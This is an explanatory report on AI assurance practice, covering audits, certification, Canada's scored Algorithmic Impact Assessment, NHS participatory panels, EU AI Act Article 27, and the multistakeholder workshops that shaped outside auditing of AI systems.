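# AI assurance in practice and the workshops that develop it

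## What AI assurance is and who carries it out

AI assurance is the work of checking whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is trustworthy, and of reporting the findings to people who must decide whether to rely on it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means collecting information on how a system performs and how its owners manage it. Evaluating means comparing that information with agreed benchmarks. Communicating can mean anything from giving a company's own managers a dashboard to issuing a public certificate. The term began in accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before it reached AI. The main tools of AI assurance are impact assessments, audits and certification. In workshops, regulators, companies, researchers and civil society groups have worked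 out much of how to use these tools.

People want AI assurance because they cannot check the systems themselves. When a bank buys a system to screen loan applications, the bank, its regulator and the applicants all have to rely on someone else's claim that the system works, and the party that knows most about it is usually the company selling it. According to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told a conference of chartered accountants that if a vendor calls its system correct, fair and unbiased, "you must have reasons to trust that".

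*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government advisory body, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is whether people rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether they should. Relying on a bad system exposes people to harm, while avoiding a good one means they lose its benefits. Preventing both mistakes requires reliable evidence about the system and a way to communicate it, since even a careful test report is of little use to a buyer who can't understand it.

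### The parts of an engagement

Accountants call a single piece of assurance work an engagement, and CDEI took its description of an engagement's parts from them. In a hypothetical case, a software company (the developer) builds a system that reads personal loan applications and recommends approval or refusal, and a bank (the deployer) buys it.

| Part | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Subject | Version 3 of the screening system, running on this bank's applicants |
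| Claim | The system approves men and women with comparable credit records at rates within two percentage points of each other |
| Criteria | The two-point limit, a definition of "comparable", the months to count |
| Evidence | Decision logs, fresh tests, documents, interviews with staff |
| Judgement | Whether the claim holds, and how sure the assessor is |
| Report | A written account of scope, conclusion and reasons |
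| User | The bank's board, which must decide whether to keep the system |

The criteria matter more than newcomers expect. Without the two-point limit, no evidence could disprove the claim "fair to men and women". The UK government guide states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". People disagree about how tight the criteria should be. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, collected public comments on the question. One commenter in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) wanted audits to stay close to yes-or-no questions, since auditors might face liability for false assurance. NTIA itself expected many audits to weigh several factors while agreed standards are missing, and it held that auditors must then disclose their scope and method so that readers can compare audits.

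The accountants' international standard treats evidence and judgement more exactly than anything written specifically for AI. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, which is its quantity, from its appropriateness, which is its quality. A million loan decisions from a bank in another country would be plenty of evidence, but not very good. The standard allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as that the approval rates are within two points. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything suggested that the claim is materially wrong. A board member reading quickly may miss the difference between the two conclusions. If the assessor can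 reach neither level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must decline to conclude or resign.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the companies that build the most capable models, recommends that an audit report state its scope, any limits on the work, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. It proposes giving relevant government bodies a lightly redacted version and outsiders a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. Because the summary leaves out the reasoning, members of the public would have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor is reliable.

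Assurance differs from consulting because it is done for the user, shown at the bottom of the table. ISAE 3000 defines assurance as work meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject, and it excludes consulting. A consultant could run the same tests on the loan system, but the results would go to the client for its own use.

### Who does the checking

The usual labels for assessors come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines a first party as whoever provides the thing being assessed. A second party has a user's interest in it, as do the bank, consumer groups and the regulators who protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Independence here means freedom from control, so a consultant who carries out an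 internal audit on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as a first party.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, instead classifies assessors by contract. An assessor that has a contract with the company under assessment is a second party, and only one without such a contract is a third party. An audit firm that the loan developer pays but does not control is therefore a third party under ISO's definition and a second party under this one. British policy leans towards ISO's usage, since the third-party providers in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) are firms with paying customers. Because the definitions differ, a reader told that a system has had "third-party assurance" still needs to check who paid for it.

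Evaluators who are more independent of the developer tend to have less access to information. The developer's own staff know which shortcuts they took and where the odd data came from. NTIA judged internal evaluation a more mature practice than external evaluation, but noted that companies may go easier on themselves and often keep the results private. Requiring them to publish might not help, because a company that expects to publish its results has a reason to look less hard for problems.

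Outside assessors can have trouble getting the information they need. The UK government's roadmap lists what they may need: the limits the developer has set on the system's use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the company's documents on how it governs the system. Some assurance services require access to the system's inner workings, while others require only the documents. Companies withhold information because they fear losing trade secrets, or because they don't know what an assessor needs and worry about sharing too much. Some have never kept the records in a usable form.

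The assessor with the most access to a system is often one the company chose and paid. CDEI warned in 2021 that companies could commission assurance selectively, for the sake of their reputation. A researcher who is not paid by the company and has signed no agreement with it avoids that pressure, but may be able to do little more than submit test applications and examine the results. But independence and access do not always conflict, and a regulator with legal power to demand records can have both. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have also piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where evaluators can examine a system without taking confidential information away.

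### One loan system, four instruments

Before the bank switches the system on, its staff carry out an impact assessment, asking whom the system could affect, how, and what the bank will do about it. They might consider applicants with irregular incomes, older people who have not borrowed for decades, and loan officers who will find it awkward to overrule a machine. They might then promise a human review of every refusal. Because the effects have not happened yet, the assessment rests on judgement and has no natural pass mark, which is why CDEI puts it at one end of a spectrum of techniques. At the other end is formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a system meets an exact requirement. It might show that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, but it could not show that the system is fair.

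Six months later, an auditor examines the system. An audit checks a system against requirements set beforehand and reports the findings. Here the gap between men and women is 1.4 points, which is within the limit. The auditor also notices that applicants over 65 do badly, but the criteria don't mention age, so the report may put this in a footnote or leave it out, and the system passes. An audit can only be as thorough as its criteria, and a decent impact assessment is one source of better criteria.

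The developer now wants to sell to forty banks without going through a separate audit for each. It applies for certification, a formal statement by an outside body that something meets specified requirements. (ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration if the developer issues it itself.) The certificate states what it covers. The certifier repeats its checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the developer no longer meets the requirements.

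The meaning of a certificate depends on what is being certified. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already certifies organisations against ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Its representative Tim McGarr explained this at the ICAEW conference and contrasted it with testing, which covers products. A developer could deserve such a certificate even if its loan model kept turning down pensioners. Certification can also apply to a person, which is how Groves and colleagues use the word, or to a method of assessment.

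Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body confirms that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but never examines the loan system itself. In Britain this is the job of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which in September 2025 was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO 42001. The case for this extra layer is that even a rigorous evaluation falls short if nobody has confidence in the evaluator, a point made in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups.

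### Two parent professions and a quarrel over words

AI assurance takes the idea of an engagement from accounting, in which a practitioner gathers evidence and states a conclusion, at a known level of confidence, for someone else's benefit. Testing against a specification, certificates that can lapse, and accreditation of certifiers came from product safety. The ISO/IEC vocabulary grew from a short list of terms about certifying manufactured goods, and people at BSI still tend to say "conformity assessment" where accountants say "assurance".

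Neither of the older fields that AI assurance draws on could supply criteria for judging AI systems. Mark Cankett of the accountancy firm Deloitte told the ICAEW conference that finance has had over 200 years to build its system of assurance, and that AI is much less settled. The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that it was unclear what requirements AI systems and their assessors should have to meet, because technical standards were still developing. Criteria are also harder to set because an AI system's behaviour can depend on where it is used. A loan model that treats one bank's customers fairly may not do so with another's, whereas a kettle that is safe in one kitchen is probably safe in the next.

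The terms "assurance" and "audit" are not used consistently. The UK government treats audits as one kind of assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University, who built and tried out their own procedure, contrast the two in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes for fault, mostly after deployment. Assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and helps the people responsible improve it. They accept that an audit can be a major part of assurance.

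Their reason is fair, since audits that look only at a model's outputs miss the organisation around it and seldom lead to anyone being held to account. But the contrast fits accounting less well than they suggest. The full title of ISAE 3000 is "Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information", which makes a financial audit one kind of assurance. An assessor who helps fix a system is also moving towards consulting, and will be checking some of their own work if they later vouch for the system.

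Practitioners do not agree either. Among the 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed, several with experience in fields such as financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for its strict regulatory sense, while others found the word useful for explaining their services to clients. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a joint paper from an accountancy body and an accountancy firm, found that policy texts used "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and replaced them all with "assessment". It sorts assessments by whether they examine governance, conformity with rules, or performance.

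### What workshops are for

A multistakeholder workshop is a meeting of groups with different interests, and it can serve three purposes in AI assurance. One is to gather evidence for a single assessment. The bank could review sample refusals with past applicants, debt advisers and loan officers, and include their comments in the impact assessment alongside the test results. NTIA's list of questions for an auditor includes whether the company adequately sought the views of workers, consumers and communities. A record of such a meeting would be part of the answer, though its value would depend mostly on who attended.

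Another job is to design a method or a standard. Imperial College London hosted one such event with ICAEW, the UK's statistics regulator and the government's technology department, among others. In *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance*, Ralton describes a series of design "sprints" in which participants worked on assurance services for AI in healthcare, mental health, taxation and insurance. Scenario exercises like these force people to be specific, but showing that the resulting service would work requires a trial on a real system.

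Workshops can also advise on a rule or a policy. The UK government held roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance providers before it published its 2025 roadmap. Participants give opinions but ministers decide, so a record of who attended doesn't show whether ministers followed anyone's advice.

Most of these events split participants into breakout groups. *AI Governance Day*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes 20 tables of ten. Each table mixed ministers or regulators with UN staff and people from industry, academia and civil society, plus an expert adviser and a notetaker. The mix keeps participants from talking only to others from their own sector, but the record of each discussion depends on one person's notes.

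Live polls are quicker but less scientific than they look. At a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026, organisers asked which policies would do most to raise demand for outside assurance. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, reports that 46% of 76 respondents picked legislation and 41% picked greater transparency, such as registers of AI uses and reports of incidents, a difference of about four people. The workshop was part of a summit where in-person attendance was by invitation only, according to the AI Standards Hub, so the results reflect the views of interested specialists and cannot be taken as those of the companies that would have to buy the assurance.

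Many workshops also adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. All Tech Is Human's *AI Assurance Ecosystem Workshop held in London on July 17, 2025* records one such meeting. The AI testing company Resaro ran another in 2025 for 35 experts, and Chin's *Opening note* gives the usual reason for the rule, which is that it encourages candour. A company's safety lead may well admit to a failed test only in a closed room. But the rule also makes the summary harder to interpret. If it records that "participants" favoured voluntary standards, a reader cannot tell whether the regulators in the room thought so or only the vendors.

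## Impact assessments and the workshops within them, from 2018

The bank in the loan example wrote its impact assessment before the system had refused anyone. The practice comes from environmental policy. From 1970, US law required a federal agency planning a dam or a motorway to publish an account of the likely damage and take comments on it. The agency could still build the dam, but it could no longer claim that nobody had considered the damage. The idea spread to privacy law, and since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance.

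The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, applied the idea to AI. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) was an outline for a task force that New York City was about to set up on its agencies' use of algorithms. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) published the full proposal in April, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Before buying a system, a public agency would announce the plan and publish its own assessment of how the system might affect people. The public would then have a period to comment, followed by a further period in which residents could challenge the agency if they thought it had dismissed a problem. Outside researchers would get access to study the system, and the agency would have to renew the assessment at intervals.

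In this design, other people use the agency's self-assessment as a basis for their objections. Reisman and colleagues wanted communities to be able to decide "where – or if –" the use of a system was acceptable. Later schemes have kept the self-assessment but differ a good deal in how much of the rest of the design they include.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada soon made such assessments compulsory. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020. The directive covers systems that make or support a federal department's decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, such as who gets a benefit or a permit. The department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire.

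Officials drafted both documents through many meetings, listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. More than 100 people from federal departments attended a workshop in January 2018. A smaller design session followed in February, and an "AI Day" in May drew 120 participants from industry, universities and government. Later that year, officials consulted the privacy commissioner and held sessions with universities and research bodies in Toronto and Montreal. The list for 2018 includes no organisation of benefit claimants or immigrants, who would be subject to the decisions.

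In 2022 officials consulted more widely, hearing from over 30 groups, including the Canadian Human Rights Commission, trade unions and networks of federal employees from disadvantaged groups. The version they issued in April 2023 had new questions about effects on people with disabilities and about the reasons for automating. That sequence suggests the wider consultation mattered, though the list doesn't link any question to a particular meeting.

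The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that oversees federal administration, publishes the current scoring rules in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The last column below is for an invented system that ranks applications for a farm-relief grant and recommends refusals.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Farm-relief system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
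| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **61** |

The first six areas measure risk, and their total is the raw impact score. The other two measure what the department is doing about the risk, and their total is the mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The farm-relief system scored 61 out of 77 for mitigation, just short of the 61.6 it needed. Its impact score therefore stays at 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it in Level III, "high impact".

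With one more mitigation point, the deduction would apply. The score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the system would be in Level II, "moderate impact". Any project with a raw score between roughly 51% and 59% can drop a level through the deduction.

The level decides what the department must do next. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its April 2023 text, set these duties among others:

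| Level | Score | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

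A department could also meet the review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The requirements for public notices, explanations of decisions and staff training also become more demanding at higher levels. Some duties apply at every level, such as testing for bias and telling people how to contest a decision. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but the type of outside review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

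For the farm-relief system, then, a single mitigation point determines whether a person has to make each final decision and whether the deputy head has to sign. Two published assessments applied the rule on an older scale, with maximums of 126 for the raw score and 46 for mitigation. One Government of Canada assessment had 37 mitigation points, just above the 36.8 needed for the deduction. This lowered its raw score from 54 to 46, but it was in Level II either way. The other, from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritises claims, had 29 mitigation points and so got no deduction. Its raw score of 30 put it at 24%, just low enough for Level I. The questionnaire and its formula are public, so a team could try out answers until it liked the result, but two cases are far too few to show that departments aim for the thresholds.

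The questions about data carry more points than the questions about harm to people. A system with the maximum score for "decision" and "impact" and zero in every other area would score 60 out of 169 and be rated moderate. No real project would have zeros in all the other areas, but the example shows how adding up the points can understate a serious harm. The instructions also tell staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question, a team can lower its score by not finding out. The department must complete the assessment again before launch, which gives it a chance to answer the questions it couldn't answer earlier.

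### What Canadian departments have published

Departments were slow to start. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the public register had 18 entries by April 2024. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

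Comparing the 22 assessments with the 409 AI systems in the federal AI Register, which the government released in November 2025, would be unfair to the departments. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry in the register and found that 86% of the systems are for internal use. A tool that summarises memos, for example, makes no decision about a member of the public. The remaining 14% is still more than 50 systems, but some of those may also fall outside the directive, so the comparison doesn't show how many assessments are missing.

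The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covered problems with the directive's scope, with peer review and with the timing of publication. Two years later, and five years after the directive took effect, the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) listed among its goals to "increase and verify" departmental compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how a system meets the rules and send it to the Secretariat before the system launches.

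In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, the immigration department said that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had received a perfect score on the relevant questions in a government-wide management review. It had also published more assessments than any other department. These measures cover only whether the department did the paperwork, so it could score perfectly even if an assessment missed the worst effect of a system.

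### The patient panel for NHS scans

A British design from 2022 gives outsiders a much larger part. The NHS, the UK's public health service, was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans that companies and academics could use for research or to train medical products. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed that every team wanting the data should first go through an assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute divided it into seven stages:

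1. The applicants do a "reflexive exercise", in which they write down the project's purpose, its intended uses, and the harms and benefits they can foresee.
2. The NHS data access committee filters the applications and decides which go forward.
3. The applicants attend a participatory workshop with a panel of patients and members of the public.
4. The applicants work the panel's points into their written assessment.
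5. The committee reads the result and decides whether to grant access.
6. The NHS publishes the completed assessment.
7. The applicants revisit it as the project goes on, particularly after a major change to the system.

At the workshop, the panel sees the project and the list of harms and benefits from the first stage. Panel members question the applicants, judge whether the scenarios are plausible and serious, and can add others. Suppose a company wants chest X-rays to train a system that sorts urgent scans from routine ones. Its own list covers missed tumours and faster treatment. A patient on the panel asks who will tell her that a computer put her scan at the back of the queue, and whether she can ask for a person to look again. The company, which had considered error rates but not these questions, now has to add them to its assessment and explain what it will do. The committee can consider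 the answer when it decides.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) takes applicants through the same process and has a separate appendix on the workshops. The design is attractive because applicants need the scans, which gives them a reason to take the panel seriously, and because the committee that judges their answers does not work for them. In Canada, by contrast, the department that wants the system fills in the form itself and needs no outside approval for systems below Level IV.

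The workshop has two weaknesses. The applicants write up what the panel told them, and they may soften it. The panel also meets before the applicants have the data, so when a team is training a new product, the panel can only discuss a plan. It might well ask whether the system will work for people with darker skin or unusual anatomy, but nobody can know yet.

The NHS Transformation Directorate described the assessment as "being trialled" for collections such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database. There seem to be no published findings from that trial, so it is still unclear whether the process works in practice. Useful evidence would include how often a panel raised a harm that the applicants had missed, and whether the committee ever turned an applicant down because of one.

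### Audits by people without technical training

Participatory auditing avoids the problem of timing because participants examine a system that already exists. The University of Glasgow leads the largest British effort, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM). Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2025) describe the project in a paper for a workshop in Yokohama. Its consortium of seven academic institutions began work in May 2024, has funding for 47 months, and aims to let people without AI expertise carry out audits.

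The project's method centres on "events", which are things an AI application causes that may affect somebody, each with one or more measures. In the loan example, a pensioner might name the event "the system refuses a creditworthy person over 65", and the measure would be the rate of such refusals in each age group. If affected people had chosen the events, the bank's auditor would have had a criterion on age from the start.

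The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the project released a free tool for organisations, policymakers and the public in February 2026. The release shows that the team has turned its method into working software, but not that lay auditors find harms that specialists miss, or that companies act on those findings. A fair test would give the same system to a lay group and a professional team, compare the harms they list, and track which ones the owner fixes.

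### Article 27 and the international standard

Rule-makers can also test their drafts before adopting them. *AI Impact Assessment* (2021), from the Facebook-backed programme Open Loop, describes a "policy prototyping" experiment in which ten companies, most of them European, applied a draft rule on impact assessment to their own products as if it were law. Trials like this are a good way to find instructions that nobody can follow. But because all the participants were companies, this one could hardly test whether the rule would protect people from those companies.

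The EU AI Act has since made one kind of assessment a legal duty. Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk AI system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A European version of the bank in the loan example would therefore have to do an assessment. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) traces the roots of the duty and proposes the elements of a model template.

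The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and explain how humans will oversee the system. It also needs a plan for responding if those risks materialise, including a way for people to complain. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces further provisions. The duty applies to the first use of the system, and the deployer must update the assessment when something in it changes. The deployer must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, on a standard template.

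One provision could undo much of this by allowing the deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an earlier assessment or on one the system's provider has already done. This saves banks that use the same loan system from writing near-identical documents. It also lets the company selling the system decide which harms each bank will consider, even though the effects depend on who the bank's customers are.

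There is little experience of applying Article 27 so far, and much of the recent work has gone into guidance on how to comply. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, called in 2025 for clear and consistent guidance. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities. The Dutch government already had its own human rights assessment for algorithms. According to NL Digital Government, the assessment was updated in February 2026 to fit the Act and to reflect what officials had learned from using it.

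Organisations outside the EU, or outside Article 27, can now use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO and IEC published in 2025. It gives guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, how to document the results, and how to fit the work into existing risk management. Because it sets no requirements, a certifier can't certify an assessment against it. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard from the loan example, does require organisations to have a process for assessing impacts, and a certificate under it would confirm that the process exists. Neither standard specifies which harms an organisation must treat as serious.

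### The trouble with assessing yourself

The main objection to impact assessments is that the organisation that wants to launch a system also decides whether the system is in scope, which effects to list, how bad they are and whom to ask. It can get a favourable result without lying. In an interview with Research Money about Canada's tool, Fenwick McKelvey said that a questionnaire might be a weak means of evaluation and that the score left room for interpretation. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) calls the Canadian version "checklist-style".

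Even so, self-assessment has advantages, because a system's designers know it best and can still change it easily. A team that has to write down who might lose a benefit may notice a problem that no outsider would hear about until much later. The schemes described here rely on publication, outside review and participation to keep less conscientious teams from treating the assessment as a formality.

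Publication is the easiest of these, and the Canadian evidence for it is mixed. Anyone can read the assessments, check the scores and see which departments have published nothing, and this has allowed journalists and researchers to count the assessments. But the final version comes out just before launch, when the department has already built or bought the system. AI Now wanted the public to comment before the purchase. What readers can learn also depends on what the form covers. Das and colleagues found that entries in the AI Register described technical functions and efficiency but left out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run the systems. They call the result "visibility without contestability". Register entries are far shorter than impact assessments, so the criticism applies less strongly to the assessments. The EU Act requires public authorities,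 but not private banks, to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database.

Outside review should be stronger, provided that reviewers see the right material. Canada's 2023 Directive on Automated Decision-Making required experts to review the automated system, but that requirement didn't mention the impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding the assessment and its supporting documents to what reviewers examine. The department may also choose a vendor under contract as its reviewer, which brings back the problem of assessors chosen and paid by their clients. The University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government* says that two of the university's researchers found no other country using peer review for this kind of assessment, so they took privacy and environmental assessments and research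 ethics as their models.

Reviewers have more influence when they can refuse a request than when they can only comment on it. The NHS committee, for example, can withhold the scans. Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the regulator of a finished assessment but does not require the regulator to approve it before launch. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) sets out civil society demands on the article, including authorities that can act before harm occurs and ways to challenge an assessment's results.

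Unlike the other two, participation addresses the objection about who chooses which harms to assess. A regulator or an expert can check the answers on a form and still share the organisation's idea of what matters. Yet participation is optional nearly everywhere. Canada's tool gives up to 10 of its 77 mitigation points for consultation, so a department could consult nobody and still pass the 80% mark. Government of Canada (2025) guidance on peer review recommends including people from affected groups "where possible". The EU Act mentions consulting them in its preamble, but Article 27 does not require it. CECU points out that public participation needs additional money, which a voluntary recommendation doesn't provide.

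## Early workshops and the case for outside auditors, 2019 to 2023

Consulting the public can bring new harms to an organisation's attention, but somebody still has to check whether the system works as the organisation says. Around 2020 there was little agreement on who should do this or how. One group of researchers wrote an audit procedure for a company's own staff to use. Two years later the procedure's first author was arguing for outside auditors, and by then the British and US governments were holding workshops on AI assurance and AI risk.

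### An audit from the inside

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an audit that a company runs on its own product before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. A dedicated team of employees checks the product against the company's own AI principles, because there is no agreed outside standard. The authors describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think an industry that releases products quickly needs to slow down.

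| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the system is for, whom it may affect and which principles apply | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records and note what is missing | Checklist of required records; model cards and datasheets |
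| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Test results; ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

A model card describes how engineers built a model and how well it works for different groups of people, and a datasheet does something similar for a dataset. The design history file, which comes from the medical device industry, collects the records somebody would need to reconstruct the main decisions later.

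The paper follows an invented consultancy whose client wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. In the mapping stage, the auditors realise that the booth may fail people with autism, or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual. The dataset's records show that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. Tests then show that the detector works less well for some under-represented groups. The engineers could retrain it on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. A second client wants software to screen for child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family, so the consultancy may cancel the project after the audit.

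Unlike most outside auditors, an employee can inspect the training data and earlier versions of the model, read the design documents, and ask an engineer why the team preferred false alarms to missed cases. In the loan example, an outside auditor might discover that pensioners do badly, but an employee might find the gap in the data that causes this and get it fixed before anyone is refused a loan.

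Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit could turn into reputation management. They also don't specify how similar the results for different groups must be for a system to pass. This is a serious gap, because a product team that sets the limit after seeing its test results can nearly always choose one it meets. Since both clients are fictional, the paper can't show whether a real company would cancel a profitable product on its auditors' advice.

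### The San Francisco workshop

People outside an AI company cannot easily check what it claims. Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can give the same reasons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed giving independent auditors secure, privileged access to this information so that they could test the developer's claims.

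Their report began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The report lists 35 participants from universities, AI companies and civil society organisations. The organisers had written a white paper beforehand and invited experts on its topics. Third-party auditing was one of those topics, so the idea predated the workshop, though the workshop may have improved it.

Writing the report took another year. Some participants stayed on and recruited new authors, and only 14 of the 35 participants are among the report's 59 authors. After comments from outside reviewers, they narrowed the subject from trust in AI development to "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count against them. The report names everyone who attended, which few workshop reports do, but it doesn't record who argued for what, so readers can't separate the workshop's conclusions from those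 of the later authors.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that fewer than a third of the participants were women and that people of colour were under-represented. They also wanted more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries and political views. These groups have often been harmed by faulty systems, and they might have chosen different claims to verify.

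The report's first recommendation, out of ten, was that a coalition should set up a task force on how to conduct and pay for third-party audits. The task force would decide which applications to audit first, how to protect intellectual property, and how far to standardise audits while the technology was still changing. Payment was awkward because the money would have to come from the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers. One option was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcome it wants and private bodies compete to provide the detailed oversight. Competition might make oversight cheaper, but it might also reward the most lenient overseer if companies can choose their own.

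No single task force of this kind seems to have followed, but governments and non-profits have since worked on most of its questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* addressed these questions again in 2026 with a scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

Another recommendation, that developers try paying outsiders to find bias, had a quicker result. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that Twitter held at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021. The company published the code it used to crop images and offered cash prizes for demonstrating bias in it. But users had already complained about the cropping, and their complaints probably did more than the report to prompt the contest.

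### What outside auditors lacked

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued for outside auditors. They objected that most US proposals specified what a company's audit should contain but left the company to carry it out. They put impact assessments in the same category. Internal staff tend to look for problems that worry customers and regulators. A company that sells policing software, for example, listens to the police more than to the people they stop. Staff who do find something serious may not be able to publish it. Raji and colleagues say that Google, for example, dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked their criticism of large language models.

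Their best example of what outsiders can add is Gender Shades, an audit of facial recognition products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, regularly tested such products but for years did not compare their errors across demographic groups. The outside researchers who ran Gender Shades did compare them, and found that the products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. NIST had overlooked that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

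One success doesn't establish a working system of audits, though, so the paper compared audits in finance, food, healthcare, transport and other fields. It concluded that the results depend on how auditors choose their targets and criteria, how independent they are, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards apply to them, and what has to happen after they report.

The survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues gives some idea of AI auditors' situation on each point. The researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Fifty-six respondents had taken part in an audit, and some questions received only 43 answers. Most respondents were in the United States, so the results provide little evidence about auditing elsewhere.

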